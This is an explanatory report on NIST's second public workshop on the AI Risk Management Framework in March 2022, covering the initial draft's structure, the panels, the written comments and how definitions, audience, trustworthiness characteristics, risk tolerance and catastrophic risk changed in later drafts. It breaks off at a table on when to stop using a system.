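# NIST's second workshop on the AI Risk Management Framework, March 2022

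## The initial draft and the three-day workshop

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organizations that design, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it at the direction of Congress and released the final version, AI RMF 1.0, on January 26, 2023. According to its website, NIST is now revising the framework. The agency held a public online workshop on the first full draft on March 29–31, 2022. Workshop participants and written commenters disagreed about whom the framework covers, how organizations should judge and act on risk, and how far bias depends on the setting in which people use a system.

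NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, which at first worked on measures of length, mass, temperature and electricity. It still works mostly by publishing standards, measurements and guidance that others may adopt, and it has no power to license or ban AI systems.

### From the statute to the draft

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense authorization act. It directs NIST to work with public and private organizations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" and to update it periodically. Congress gave NIST two years to produce the framework, and NIST finished 25 days late.

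Congress wanted the framework to include standards, best practices and procedures for building trustworthy AI systems, assessing their trustworthiness and reducing their risks. It also wanted common definitions of explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, fairness, bias and several other properties, which helps explain why so much of the draft is about vocabulary. Lawmakers asked for case studies of the framework in use and for alignment with international standards where appropriate, and they barred NIST from requiring any particular product or service. Congress authorized $64 million for fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025, for all of NIST's AI work under the same section of the law.

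NIST began with a request for information, published in the Federal Register (2021) on July 29. It argued that a framework was needed because people disagreed about what trustworthiness involves, who is responsible for it at each stage of a system's life, and how to check that a system lives up to stated principles. NIST proposed to develop the framework through successive drafts and open workshops, as it had done with its Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework. It defined "managing" a risk as identifying it, assessing it, responding to it and communicating about it. An organization could respond by avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring or accepting the risk. NIST (2021) later extended the deadline for public responses from August 19 to September 15.

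The first workshop followed on October 19–21, 2021. Its three days covered what need the framework should meet, what to measure in a trustworthy system and how to structure the document (NIST, 2021). Seven of the outside speakers returned in March, so the second workshop partly continued the earlier discussion. They included Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, Christian Troncoso of the software trade group BSA and Karine Perset of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

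On December 13 the agency put out a short outline, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021). It proposed three components, on the model of the cybersecurity and privacy frameworks:

- a Core, which lists activities and outcomes;
- Profiles, which adapt the Core to a particular sector, technology or use;
- Implementation Tiers, which help an organization judge whether its processes, staff and tools are sufficient for the risks it faces.

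The Core already had its four functions (Map, Measure, Manage and Govern) and some sample categories, but NIST had left the subcategories column blank. The paper also contained a passage on long-term, low-probability, high-impact effects, which mentioned "catastrophic risks to society" and the alignment of increasingly powerful systems. NIST dropped that passage from the March draft.

### What participants had in front of them

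NIST released the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on March 17, twelve days before the workshop opened. Part 1, on motivation, took up nearly two thirds of the draft's 20 pages. NIST used it to set out the framework's scope and audience, explain what it meant by risk and why AI risk is hard to measure, and sort the characteristics of trustworthy AI into three classes. In a box on the first page, NIST warned that the framework is neither a checklist nor a way to certify a system.

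Part 2 of the draft contained the Core, which has four functions. Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories that describe a specific outcome or action. The draft had 16 categories: four under Map, three under Measure, three under Manage, and six under Govern.

- Map: the organization establishes what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it will affect, and identifies the risks that come with that context, including whether it needs AI for the job at all.
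- Measure: it assesses, analyzes and tracks those risks, with numbers where it can and with qualitative judgment where it can't.
- Manage: it ranks the risks and acts on them, which may mean deploying the system as it is, deploying it under extra testing or controls, or withdrawing it.
- Govern: it builds the culture, rules and lines of responsibility on which the other three functions depend.

Govern comes last in the draft, though an organization would presumably need it first. NIST had explained in the concept paper that it chose this order to stress that governance is a continual requirement, and that strong oversight at the start of a system's life is not enough if it lapses as the system changes. In the draft, NIST called Govern "cross-cutting" and told users they could perform the other functions in any order once a governance structure was in place, although starting with Map would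 usually work best. It expected users to go through the functions more than once.

The initial draft was incomplete. NIST deferred the Profiles to a later draft and invited outsiders to contribute some. It also deferred the section on how an organization could tell whether the framework was working, apart from a paragraph encouraging periodic evaluation. Part 3, the Practice Guide, was a single note in which NIST promised an online companion with examples and sample practices. NIST left out the Implementation Tiers but offered to restore them if stakeholders found them helpful.

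These gaps limited the feedback NIST could expect. For the practices relevant to each of the four functions, the draft refers readers to "a companion document" that NIST had not yet released. Participants could therefore judge whether the listed outcomes were the right ones, but they had much less information for judging whether a hospital or a bank could achieve them. The draft also had no place for the case studies that Congress had asked for, though a finished Profile would have come closest.

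NIST asked reviewers eight numbered questions and invited comments on anything else. It asked whether the draft covered AI risks properly and at the right level of detail for different uses, whether it was flexible enough to last as technology and standards changed, and whether it would help organizations decide how to understand, communicate and manage those risks. It also asked whether the functions, categories and subcategories were complete and clear, and whether the draft fit with existing risk management practice and with the standards work of the engineering body IEEE and the international AI committee ISO/IEC SC 42. Finally, it asked what was missing and whether the companion guide, described as "soon to be published", would be useful. Comments were due by April 29.

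### Thirteen panels in three days

The workshop ran from 11 a.m. to about 4 p.m. Eastern time each day. NIST (2022) scheduled 13 panels, totaling roughly twelve hours. The panels had 38 panelists and 12 moderators, not counting the closing synthesis, which reused moderators from earlier sessions. The first two days covered the whole framework, and the third dealt with bias, on which NIST had published a separate report, SP 1270, in the same week as the draft.

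The agenda ties the first five panels to named parts of the draft. For the rest, the table gives the nearest passage.

| Day | Panel | Part of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| March 29 | 1. Risk framing and audience | Part 1: audience; framing risk |
| March 29 | 2. Map | Part 2: Core |
| March 29 | 3. Measure | Part 2: Core |
| March 29 | 4. Manage | Part 2: Core |
| March 30 | 5. Govern | Part 2: Core |
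| March 30 | 6. Standards and frameworks | Part 1: comparison with OECD, EU and US government documents |
| March 30 | 7. International perspectives | Part 1: aim of working under any legal regime |
| March 30 | 8. Closing and next steps | Whole draft |
| March 31 | 9–13. Health care, datasets, testing, design, human oversight | Part 1: managing bias |

The trustworthiness characteristics fill about six of the draft's 20 pages, but no panel had them as its main subject. The October workshop had spent much of a day on them, while the March agenda included them only as something to apply under Map. The exception was bias, which has two short paragraphs in the draft but got a full day of the March workshop.

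Elham Tabassi, who led the work for NIST, opened the first day. She was followed by Alondra Nelson, then acting head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was preparing what it called a Bill of Rights for an Automated Society. The White House published Nelson's speech as prepared for delivery, under the title *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the AI Risk Management Framework Workshop* (Nelson, 2022). It appears to be the only full text from any speaker at the event. Nelson praised NIST for bringing "socio-technical" issues into standards work, which means treating a system's risks as coming from how people and institutions use it as well as from its data and algorithms. Nelson called this a big innovation for an institution that had started out with weights and measures.

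Nelson also challenged participants to work on "transforming principles into practices", observing that people in technology policy had been talking about AI principles for years, and singled out the "great unfinished 'Part 3'" as the part that would make the framework easier to apply. Nelson's examples of practices were testing a model on data that resemble its real use, monitoring it after release, consulting the public before introducing a technology into a community, and keeping a person available when an automated system fails someone. Nelson argued that a technology should have such guardrails where it meaningfully affects people's rights, opportunities or access to vital needs. That position is stronger than the one in NIST's draft, which lists outcomes and lets each organization choose among them. Nelson did not present the two as conflicting, and counted voluntary standards, procurement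 rules and agency action among the tools the government would need.

### The record of the discussion

NIST left a patchy record of what the panelists argued. It posted recordings, which it announced in its bulletin *Initial Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). On its workshop page, NIST (2022) had promised "robust online forums" alongside the panels, but the page lists only speaker biographies and the panelists' suggested references, with no transcript, written summary or forum archive. *AI RMF Development* (2021), NIST's page on the whole process, mentions a brief summary of the responses to the 2021 request for information, but none for the March workshop or the comments on the first draft.

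The reading lists are of some use because they show what speakers thought relevant, but they don't record what the speakers said. For the panel on risk framing, NIST (2022) listed one item, BSA's own framework on bias. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University who spoke on the standards panel, posted a longer page of resources, most of them from IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In *Building the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Matthews gave both organizations as affiliations.

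The nearest thing to minutes comes from the law firm Wiley. Its client note, *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), picks out five main points from the first two days:

- the importance of a common language for risk management;
- the need to treat risk management as continuous, throughout a system's life;
- the difficulty of defining terms such as "risk" and "AI";
- the question of who the framework's audience should be;
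- the large stock of existing standards that could help the framework work alongside others, and the complicated relationship between standards and regulation.

NIST had already written the first two points into the draft as aims, so they suggest agreement more than dispute. Definitions and audience look like open problems, and Wiley reported that NIST would consider the definitions further. But Wiley didn't report who made any of the points, who disagreed with whom, or what people argued on the third day. Its lawyers also selected the points for business readers.

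Written comments make up by far the largest part of the record. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has 90 entries. ACM's US technology policy committee appears twice under different forms of its name, and two entries are anonymous, so there were at most 89 distinct commenters. Commenters include Google, OpenAI, the US Chamber of Commerce, Germany's federal information security office, the Urban Institute and several dozen individuals and small firms. Avanade, a technology consultancy, returned NIST's draft with sticky notes in the margins instead of sending a letter. When NIST released the final version, it counted about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations over the whole process, which would make this round a little under a quarter of the total.

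Nine of the 38 panelists came from organizations on the list, and a tenth, Roy Sugimura, a Japanese panelist on standards, filed under his own name. Some positions from the workshop can therefore be followed into the written filings. Three of the nine were among the four panelists on risk framing. They came from BSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The other six came from the Consumer Technology Association, America's Health Insurance Plans, the Defense Department's Joint AI Center, Microsoft, Accenture and IBM. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group whose Catherine Aiken moderated the Map panel, also filed.

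NIST's two versions of the agenda give different affiliations for Razvan Amironesei, a panelist on datasets. The printable version lists Google, which filed a comment, while the web version, *Agenda*, lists "Independent Scholar".

Seven of the nine overlapping organizations are companies or trade associations. Nobody on the Manage panel came from an organization on the list, and the panel's moderator did not join the closing synthesis, so the discussion of how to respond to a risk once an organization has found it is less well documented than the discussion of how to frame one. Most of the academics who spoke on bias have no matching letter. Anthropic, whose Jack Clark sat on the Measure panel, isn't on the list either. The deadline for letters was four weeks after the workshop, so institutions had time to reconsider, and their letters state considered institutional positions rather than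 what their panelists said at the workshop.

It is even harder to tell how any of this changed the text. When NIST announced the draft, it promised that feedback received by April 29 "will be incorporated" into the next version. The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), released on August 18, opens by saying it "reflects and incorporates the constructive feedback received". NIST also says on its public engagement page that it considered all suggestions. These assurances are general, and NIST does not appear to have published a table matching comments with responses, as some standards bodies do. People outside the agency therefore cannot look up why a given sentence changed.

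A match between a comment and a later revision is weak evidence that the comment caused the revision. NIST staff may already have planned the change, or a dozen commenters may have asked for it. The idea may also have reached the agency through a panel, a private meeting or the earlier round of comments on the concept paper. If NIST adopted unusual wording that only one letter had proposed, it is reasonable to infer that the letter had influence, but a general shift in a direction that half the commenters favored is little evidence that any one of them did.

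## Whom the framework is for and what makes AI trustworthy

Tara Hairston of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Christian Troncoso of BSA were among the speakers NIST invited to the opening panel, on risk framing and audience, and both also signed their organizations' written comments. Those letters and several others address the draft's definition of AI, its account of the audience and its list of what makes a system trustworthy, all of which NIST had rewritten by August.

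### What counts as AI

In the March draft, NIST used "artificial intelligence" to mean algorithmic processes that "learn from data in an automated or semi-automated manner". This definition covers all machine learning, from large neural networks to credit scores based on a simple regression over past loans. It excludes programs whose rules people write by hand, such as one that checks benefit claims against coded regulations, although these programs can also wrongly deny someone a payment.

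Wiley reported that speakers at the workshop had already raised the difficulty of defining AI. In its letter, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, asked NIST to align its terms with international standards, including ISO/IEC 22989, which sets out a vocabulary for AI (ITI, 2022).

In August NIST switched to defining an "AI system", with wording adapted from the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI and from ISO/IEC 22989. It defined one as an engineered or machine-based system that, for objectives defined by humans, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. NIST added that such systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. Since the definition no longer mentions learning, it covers the hand-written benefits program. The word "system" also covers the software around a model, which is usually what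 an organization buys. Sheh, Geappen and Dietman, commenting on the second draft, called the new language much improved and singled out the term "AI system" and the use of the ISO/IEC standard.

The drawback is that the definition's limits are now unclear. A spreadsheet that forecasts sales generates predictions for a human-defined objective, and nothing in the wording clearly excludes it. The second draft's appendix on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software mostly lists problems with training, such as stale datasets, changes during training, and pre-trained models that are hard to predict. Few of these apply to hand-written rules, so the framework has less to offer for the systems that the new definition brought in. Avanade's reviewer seems to have missed the change. In a note one page after the new definition, the reviewer still assumed that an AI system is "by definition a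 system that has been trained using data".

The final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), keeps the August definition but drops "human-defined" before "objectives". The OECD made a similar change to its own definition in November 2023, and added that an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, a condition that NIST's definition does not include.

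Some industry groups worried more about having to assess too many systems. BSA argued that no organization could apply the framework to every AI feature in its supply chain, giving font recognition in word processors and spam detection in email as examples. It asked NIST for criteria to identify "consequential" systems, such as those that help decide who gets important opportunities in life. ITI wanted organizations to decide for themselves which of their systems the framework covers. NIST widened the definition anyway, and in August told organizations that they could give the lowest-risk systems lower priority.

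### From four stakeholder groups to AI actors

In the March draft, NIST arranged the framework's audience in a set of rings. At the center were "AI system stakeholders", the people and teams who commission, fund, buy, develop or deploy a system. NIST expected them to be the framework's main adopters. Next came operators and evaluators, who run a system, act on its output or test it. Outside them were external stakeholders, such as trade groups, standards bodies and advocacy organizations, and then the general public.

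The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Request for Comment on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Initial Draft* (2022) calls this detail helpful. The Alliance particularly liked that the center ring included procurement staff, who may bring AI risk into a company without realizing it. However, the Alliance also suggested subgroups.

Other commenters thought the center ring included too many roles. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), researchers affiliated with UC Berkeley, wanted NIST to separate developers from deployers. They also suggested perhaps separating "upstream" developers, such as OpenAI with its language model GPT-3, from "downstream" ones who build applications on such a model. Because one company may develop, deploy and operate the same system, they thought NIST would do better to classify roles than parties.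 They added that NIST had left out the data workers who label and clean training data, often as outsourced labor, and whose decisions affect what a system learns.

BSA said much of the Core seemed to assume that one organization could see and control a system's whole lifecycle. Under Map, for example, an organization had to consider both the setting in which a system would run and how its data was collected. An employer that buys a résumé-screening tool knows its own hiring process but may know nothing about the training data, while the vendor is in the opposite position. BSA asked NIST to explain that risk management is often a shared responsibility, without setting fixed rules on who does what. It also asked NIST to make clear that "auditors" can be a company's own staff.

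Avanade objected to the second ring because grouping operators with evaluators implied that most risk comes from building a system. With surveillance or facial recognition, most of the risk may come from use. The grouping also conflicts with the "three lines of defense", a common model in corporate risk management. In that model, the managers who run an activity own its risks, a separate risk function oversees them, and internal auditors check both. IEEE's *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) recommends that the outer ring separate people whom a system directly affects from members of the public who may never encounter it.

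In August NIST dropped the rings and adopted the OECD's term "AI actors", meaning those who play an active role in the lifecycle of an AI system. It arranged them by lifecycle stages and dimensions, also adapted from the OECD, and gave more prominence to testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). An appendix has 16 entries, mostly for tasks or roles, including design, development, deployment, procurement and impact assessment. According to FedScoop, a NIST spokesperson listed the OECD-based audience section among the main changes.

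The change answers some of the objections better than others:

- **One party with several roles.** A company can now appear under as many tasks as it performs, as Barrett and colleagues wanted.
- **Developers and deployers.** These have separate entries. Upstream developers fall under "third-party entities", and NIST warned that their technology may be opaque and their risk tolerance different from the buyer's.
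- **Data workers.** NIST included data engineers and data providers under design but did not name annotators, then or in the final version.
- **Operators and auditors.** They are still together, under "operation and monitoring".
- **Affected people.** They have their own entry, separate from the general public, but only a consultative role.

NIST also broadened the OECD's term "AI actors". Its appendix of these actors includes the general public and people who may never interact with a system, although neither group plays an active role in the lifecycle.

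NIST responded less fully to BSA's request about shared responsibility. In March it had written that human operators and their organizations "should be answerable and held accountable" for a system's outcomes. In August it referred to the "shared responsibility of all AI actors". The new wording fits BSA's wish to avoid bright lines, but it would give little help to an employer and a vendor who disagree about who should test for errors.

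In AI RMF 1.0, NIST kept the actors and added some roles. Avanade had asked in its notes on the second draft where product managers and user-interface designers fit, and the final appendix lists both under design. NIST also recommended separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. This partly addresses Avanade's original complaint, although auditors remain in the operations group.

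### Twelve characteristics in three classes

In the March draft, NIST sorted 12 properties of trustworthy AI into three classes:

- Technical characteristics: accuracy, reliability, robustness, and resilience or machine learning security. NIST described these as under developers' direct control and open to standard measurement.
- Socio-technical characteristics: explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and managing bias. These depend on how people use and perceive a system, and NIST wrote that they "cannot yet be measured through an automated process".
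- Guiding principles: fairness, accountability and transparency. These are broader social norms that organizations can turn into specific requirements.

Barrett and colleagues argued that all three classes are socio-technical. NIST had written, about the socio-technical class only, that people must use judgment to choose metrics and set thresholds, but Barrett and colleagues replied that this is true to some degree of all 12 items on the list. Even accuracy, which looks like the most purely technical item, requires judgment. Software can calculate how often a cancer detector misses a tumor or raises a false alarm, but somebody has to decide how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable for each extra tumor found. NIST had partly conceded this in the same draft, where it called the accuracy threshold for acceptable risk "highly context-dependent".

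ITI made much the same argument and added that NIST barely used the classes in the Core. BSA pointed out that a developer may lose control over accuracy once a customer deploys the system. IEEE accepted the classes but disputed their contents. It argued that automated processes can measure safety, and that privacy is an ethical value that belongs with the guiding principles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation was content with the taxonomy. NIST itself had trouble keeping the classes separate, mentioning transparency in its description of the socio-technical class and then listing it as a guiding principle.

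In August NIST replaced the three classes with a single list of seven characteristics. The table shows where the 12 items went and how NIST matched each characteristic to terms in the OECD recommendation and the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal.

| August characteristic | March items | OECD | Proposed EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Accuracy, reliability, robustness (technical) | Robustness | Technical robustness |
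| Safe | Safety (socio-technical) | Safety | Safety |
| Fair, and bias is managed | Fairness (principle); managing bias (socio-technical) | Human-centered values and fairness | Non-discrimination; diversity and fairness; data governance |
| Secure and resilient | Resilience or ML security (technical) | Security | Security and resilience |
| Transparent and accountable | Transparency, accountability (principles) | Transparency and responsible disclosure; accountability | Transparency; accountability; human agency and oversight |
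| Explainable and interpretable | Explainability, interpretability (socio-technical) | Explainability | No match given |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy (socio-technical) | Human values; respect for human rights | Privacy; data governance |

NIST kept all 12 items, and only the row on fairness and bias combines items from different classes. It changed little in the list beyond removing the labels, but it also revised the surrounding text. The sentence about human judgment now applies to every characteristic. NIST deleted the claims that developers directly control the technical characteristics and that automated processes can't measure the socio-technical ones. In AI RMF 1.0 it went further and described all the characteristics as socio-technical, as Barrett and colleagues had, so in principle it did answer the objection.

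NIST did less to put the principle into practice. Under Measure in the second draft, it told organizations to demonstrate that a deployed product is valid and reliable, and to consult domain experts, users and affected communities about their assessments. It did not ask them to record who decided how accurate a product had to be, or why. NIST did more to address ITI's complaint that the Core made little use of the characteristics. The March draft listed the properties to measure in a single subcategory, while the August draft gave most characteristics their own. Transparency and accountability did not get one until the final version.

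The single list also created a new problem. Avanade observed that "accountable" describes the people and organizations behind a system and makes little sense as a property of software. It also asked how to compare a measurement of whether a model "is explained" with one of its safety. The March classes had faults, but they kept most of what engineers test separate from what organizations owe people. NIST restored a little of this structure in its final diagram, where validity and reliability form the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency run alongside because they relate to all of them.

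### Alignment with other standards

Two panels on the second day dealt with standards and international perspectives. ITI wrote in its letter that several points from the workshop were already familiar in quality assurance. Matthews's resource page for the standards panel includes IEEE 7000, on handling ethical concerns during system design, and IEEE 1012, on verification and validation. IEEE recommended both in its letter. It suggested IEEE 1012 because that standard varies the level of checking with a system's consequences, and it wanted NIST to bring back the Implementation Tiers for a similar purpose. Barrett and colleagues preferred to leave the tiers out, partly because readers might confuse them with the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act.

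Nearly everyone wanted the framework to align with other documents, but they had different ones in mind. BSA compared the draft line by line with its own framework on bias and found extensive overlap. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and ITI both favored ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management that was still in draft. ITI matched NIST's Map function to the standard's steps of consultation and setting the scope, context and criteria, Measure to risk assessment, and Manage to risk treatment. ITI also noted that NIST used "deployment" for everything after a system's release, while ISO/IEC 22989 separates deployment from operation, re-evaluation and retirement, each with its own risks.

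In the second draft, NIST took or adapted its definitions of risk, reliability, safety and resilience from ISO documents but kept its own structure of Map, Measure, Manage and Govern. In its comments on that draft, ITI again asked NIST to align the framework with ISO/IEC 23894. Timing may explain part of NIST's reluctance, since ISO and IEC did not publish the finished standard until February 2023, shortly after AI RMF 1.0 came out.

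### Legal uses of a voluntary framework

BSA predicted in its 2022 letter that organizations would use the framework to comply with emerging laws in other countries, and said it could inform future regulation. In the August draft, NIST said the framework "is not a compliance mechanism". Several US states have since written the framework into law, though they let companies use other recognized frameworks instead.

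The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 supplement to the AI RMF. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls. The policy must take account of the AI RMF or a comparable standard.

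Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, as signed, used the framework as a benchmark for judging whether a deployer's risk management program was reasonable. Following the framework was also part of a defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 to allow time for revisions, so Colorado's current requirements may differ.

It is unclear what substantial compliance means for guidance that lets each organization choose among its outcomes. A Texas court may have to decide how many outcomes a company can skip and still rely on the defense.

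## How organizations should judge and act on risk

Organizations choose their outcomes from the framework's Core, which had 44 subcategories in March 2022 and 72 in the final version. Four workshop panels discussed the Core, one for each function. The lists they used were provisional, since NIST had labeled the March tables as examples. It dropped that label in August.

| Function | March 2022 | August 2022 | AI RMF 1.0 |
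|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 4 categories, 16 subcategories | 5 and 18 | 5 and 18 |
| Measure | 3 and 7 | 4 and 18 | 4 and 22 |
| Manage | 3 and 8 | 4 and 9 | 4 and 13 |
| Govern | 6 and 13 | 6 and 15 | 6 and 19 |
| Total | 16 and 44 | 19 and 60 | 19 and 72 |

The Measure function accounts for 15 of the 28 additions, mainly because NIST gave the characteristics of trustworthy AI separate entries. The Manage function, which covers what to do about a risk, is now the shortest.

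### The contents of the Core

In the March draft, the last entry under Map was "Benefits of the AI system outweigh the risks". Ideally, an independent third party or experts who had not been the system's front-line developers would make that judgment. In August NIST asked only that organizations base their comparison of benefits and impacts on an analysis of likelihood and magnitude, and it removed the entry from the final version. Organizations that follow the final Core still document potential benefits and costs, but no subcategory requires the benefits to be larger.

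The Measure function in the March draft called for organizations to track risks over time, particularly those that current techniques can't assess well. Avanade thought it odd that the function mentioned performance metrics but not metrics for likelihood and impact, and argued that a poor score is often not a risk. For example, if half of a system's users can't follow its explanations because they speak another language, the team has misunderstood its users or missed its design specifications. In August, NIST added that organizations should document any significant risks they decide not to measure.

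In the March draft, the first entry under Manage was whether AI "is the right tool to solve the given problem". In the later versions, organizations determine whether the system achieves its intended purpose and should proceed. This is a weaker test, because a system can do what its developers intended and still be a worse choice than a simple non-AI tool such as a form. Under the final version, organizations should also consider "viable non-AI alternative systems" when they plan their response to a risk, which partly makes up for the weaker test.

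The Manage function also covers switching off systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported this in its *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) but also wanted a contingency plan so that a shutdown would not interrupt services. It also asked for baseline recommendations on decommissioning. AI RMF 1.0 has a new entry under Govern on phasing out systems safely, but it doesn't mention continuity of service.

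The framework's Govern function covers who makes these decisions. In the March draft, NIST wanted executives to consider decisions about developing and deploying AI "ultimately to be their responsibility". In the final version, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks. The March draft also had an entry on empowering teams to decide "if and how to develop and deploy AI systems", but NIST dropped it in August.

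### Moving Govern to the front

In the August draft, NIST moved the Govern function from last to first, in keeping with its earlier assumption that users would already have governance in place.

The order matters because Govern applies to a whole organization, while the other three functions can apply to each system separately. A bank with 50 AI systems would go through Map 50 times, but it needs only one policy on who may approve a system and how much risk the bank will accept. If a team sets its own risk limit after assessing its system, it can pick one that the system already meets.

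NIST followed this reasoning only in part. Setting risk tolerances was a task under Map in March and still is in AI RMF 1.0, though the final version specifies that the tolerances are the organization's and that it should document them. NIST also added an entry under Govern on using the organization's risk tolerance to decide how much risk management is necessary. It still let users take the other functions in any order. Avanade found this odd and would have preferred a recommended order that organizations could adjust.

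### From thresholds to tolerance

The March draft had a section on risk thresholds, which NIST defined as values that trigger a response, an action or an escalation. NIST added that people sometimes call them "Key Risk Indicators". Avanade replied that an indicator and a threshold are different things, and used a customer service chatbot to explain:

- The risk is that the chatbot angers a customer.
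- The indicator is the number of customers a day who ask for a human representative.
- The threshold is 20 such customers a day.
- At that point, the responsible manager might launch a review.

The right number would depend on volume, since 20 requests are a lot for a chatbot with 100 conversations a day and very few for one with 100,000. Once a company picks a number, anyone with access to the logs can check whether a review was due.

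NIST set no risk thresholds, leaving them to system owners, organizations, industries, communities and regulators. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly agreed that organizations should define their own, referred to "high-risk AI as defined by the company", and urged NIST not to make policy judgments. Barrett and colleagues wanted NIST to provide example thresholds, perhaps based on those implicit in the EU's proposed AI Act, to help different parties reach a shared understanding. NIST could have published non-binding examples, but the Chamber would probably have objected to a list based on the EU proposal as a policy judgment.

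In August NIST replaced the section with one on risk tolerance. It adapted its definition from an ISO guide, describing risk tolerance as the readiness or appetite to bear risk to achieve one's objectives. NIST removed the definition of thresholds that Avanade had criticized instead of correcting it, and gave no examples. This made the guidance less concrete. A company may decide to tolerate some customer frustration without deciding how many complaints should lead to a review.

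Five subcategories of AI RMF 1.0 mention risk tolerance, compared with one in each of the drafts. Under the most specific, which covers safety, the organization demonstrates before deployment that the system's remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". This works much like a threshold, but the organization usually sets it. NIST told organizations to follow existing rules and guidelines on tolerance and, where there are none, to "define reasonable risk tolerance". It did not explain what would be reasonable, although Avanade had asked for simple guidance on setting a tolerance.

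All three versions also say that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where people have not resolved how to set these limits. This exception is large because people are probably most likely to disagree about acceptable risk when a technology is new and the possible harm is severe.

### Harm to the company and harm to the public

In March NIST told organizations to incorporate the AI RMF into enterprise risk management, the process a company uses to track threats to its whole business. Companies often record these threats in a risk register, which typically lists each one's likelihood and impact. Avanade objected that such programs exist to identify risks to the enterprise, so a company that adds AI to its existing register will most likely assess only the impact on itself and ignore people and society. Avanade expected the same problem when managers compare the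 risks in the register to decide where to spend money, because they would tend to protect the company's own assets and processes.

If a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects some applicants, the mistake may cost the landlord almost nothing as long as others are waiting. It would therefore rank low in the landlord's risk register, however much it harms the people rejected.

Barrett and colleagues were more positive about registers and recommended them for tracking risks that organizations can't yet measure well. The two views are compatible if companies also record harm to outsiders. Map covers harm to individuals and society in every version. But when organizations rank risks under Manage, NIST tells them to consider impact, likelihood and available resources or methods, and doesn't specify whose losses count.

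In the final version, NIST kept its advice to integrate AI into enterprise risk management and added an entry on documenting the remaining risks to buyers further down the supply chain and to end users. The new entry would not cover the rejected tenants, who are neither buyers nor end users.

### Catastrophic risk

The concept paper's passage on catastrophic risk, which NIST left out of the March draft, closely follows a comment from the Future of Life Institute. The institute, responding to NIST's 2021 request for information, had called it a great challenge to evaluate effects "characterized as being long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". NIST used the same words but softened "catastrophic or even existential risks to society" to "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society". The match is good evidence that the comment influenced the text.

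Barrett and colleagues noticed the omission. They agreed with the March draft's references to large-scale harm to the financial system and to latent risks that may grow, but found no statement that clearly corresponded to the earlier passage, and asked NIST to restore it. They gave several reasons:

- Developers can build many applications on one general-purpose model, so a flaw in the model could cause failures in several high-stakes fields at once.
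- NIST had stressed flexibility in responding to new risks as they emerge. Barrett and colleagues thought this inadequate for known hazards with catastrophic and irreversible effects.
- NIST's own guide to risk assessment in information security, SP 800-30, already includes a "catastrophic adverse effect" on its impact scale.

Their letter also contains one of the few records of what particular people said at the workshop. According to the letter, Jiahao Chen of Parity AI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute each said that dealing with a risk early helps to increase the benefits and reduce the costs of managing it. As reported, this point would apply equally to an ordinary software bug. It supports planning ahead, but it doesn't show that the panels debated catastrophic risk.

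Several other commenters wanted more on the subject. Schuett and Anderljung (2022) submitted *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit. GovAI's summary of the letter, *Submission to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, lists recommendations that include more emphasis on catastrophic risks to society, a new characteristic for misuse and abuse, and a new principle of "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions". They also wanted each organization to have an internal audit function that checks whether using the framework has improved its risk management. Parts of the Future of Life Institute's letter addressed catastrophic and unacceptable risks and how organizations document their risk calculations. The Foundation for American Innovation's blog post *NIST's Artificial Intelligence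 Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) summarizes one of the anonymous comments and argues that society needs a smart approach to such risks to gain the benefits of AI.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked NIST to state that organizations should evaluate the risk of each model on its own, because "each model is built independently of the others". The Chamber did not discuss catastrophes, but its request conflicts with the case for considering them, because Barrett and colleagues were worried about failures that many applications share. The Chamber's premise doesn't hold for products built on the same underlying model, and an organization that assessed each one separately could miss their common weakness.

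In August NIST brought back some of the concept paper's vocabulary, writing that the effects of AI systems can be long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, and systemic or localized. The concept paper had presented low-probability, high-impact effects as a challenge unique to AI, but the new sentence describes something AI shares with other technologies. It doesn't mention alignment, and NIST's list of characteristics includes neither of GovAI's proposed additions.

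### When to stop

The second draft contained a stronger statement about severe risk, which NIST kept with some changes. The March draft had raised a related question in its section on thresholds.

| | March 2022 | August 2022 | AI RMF 1.0 |
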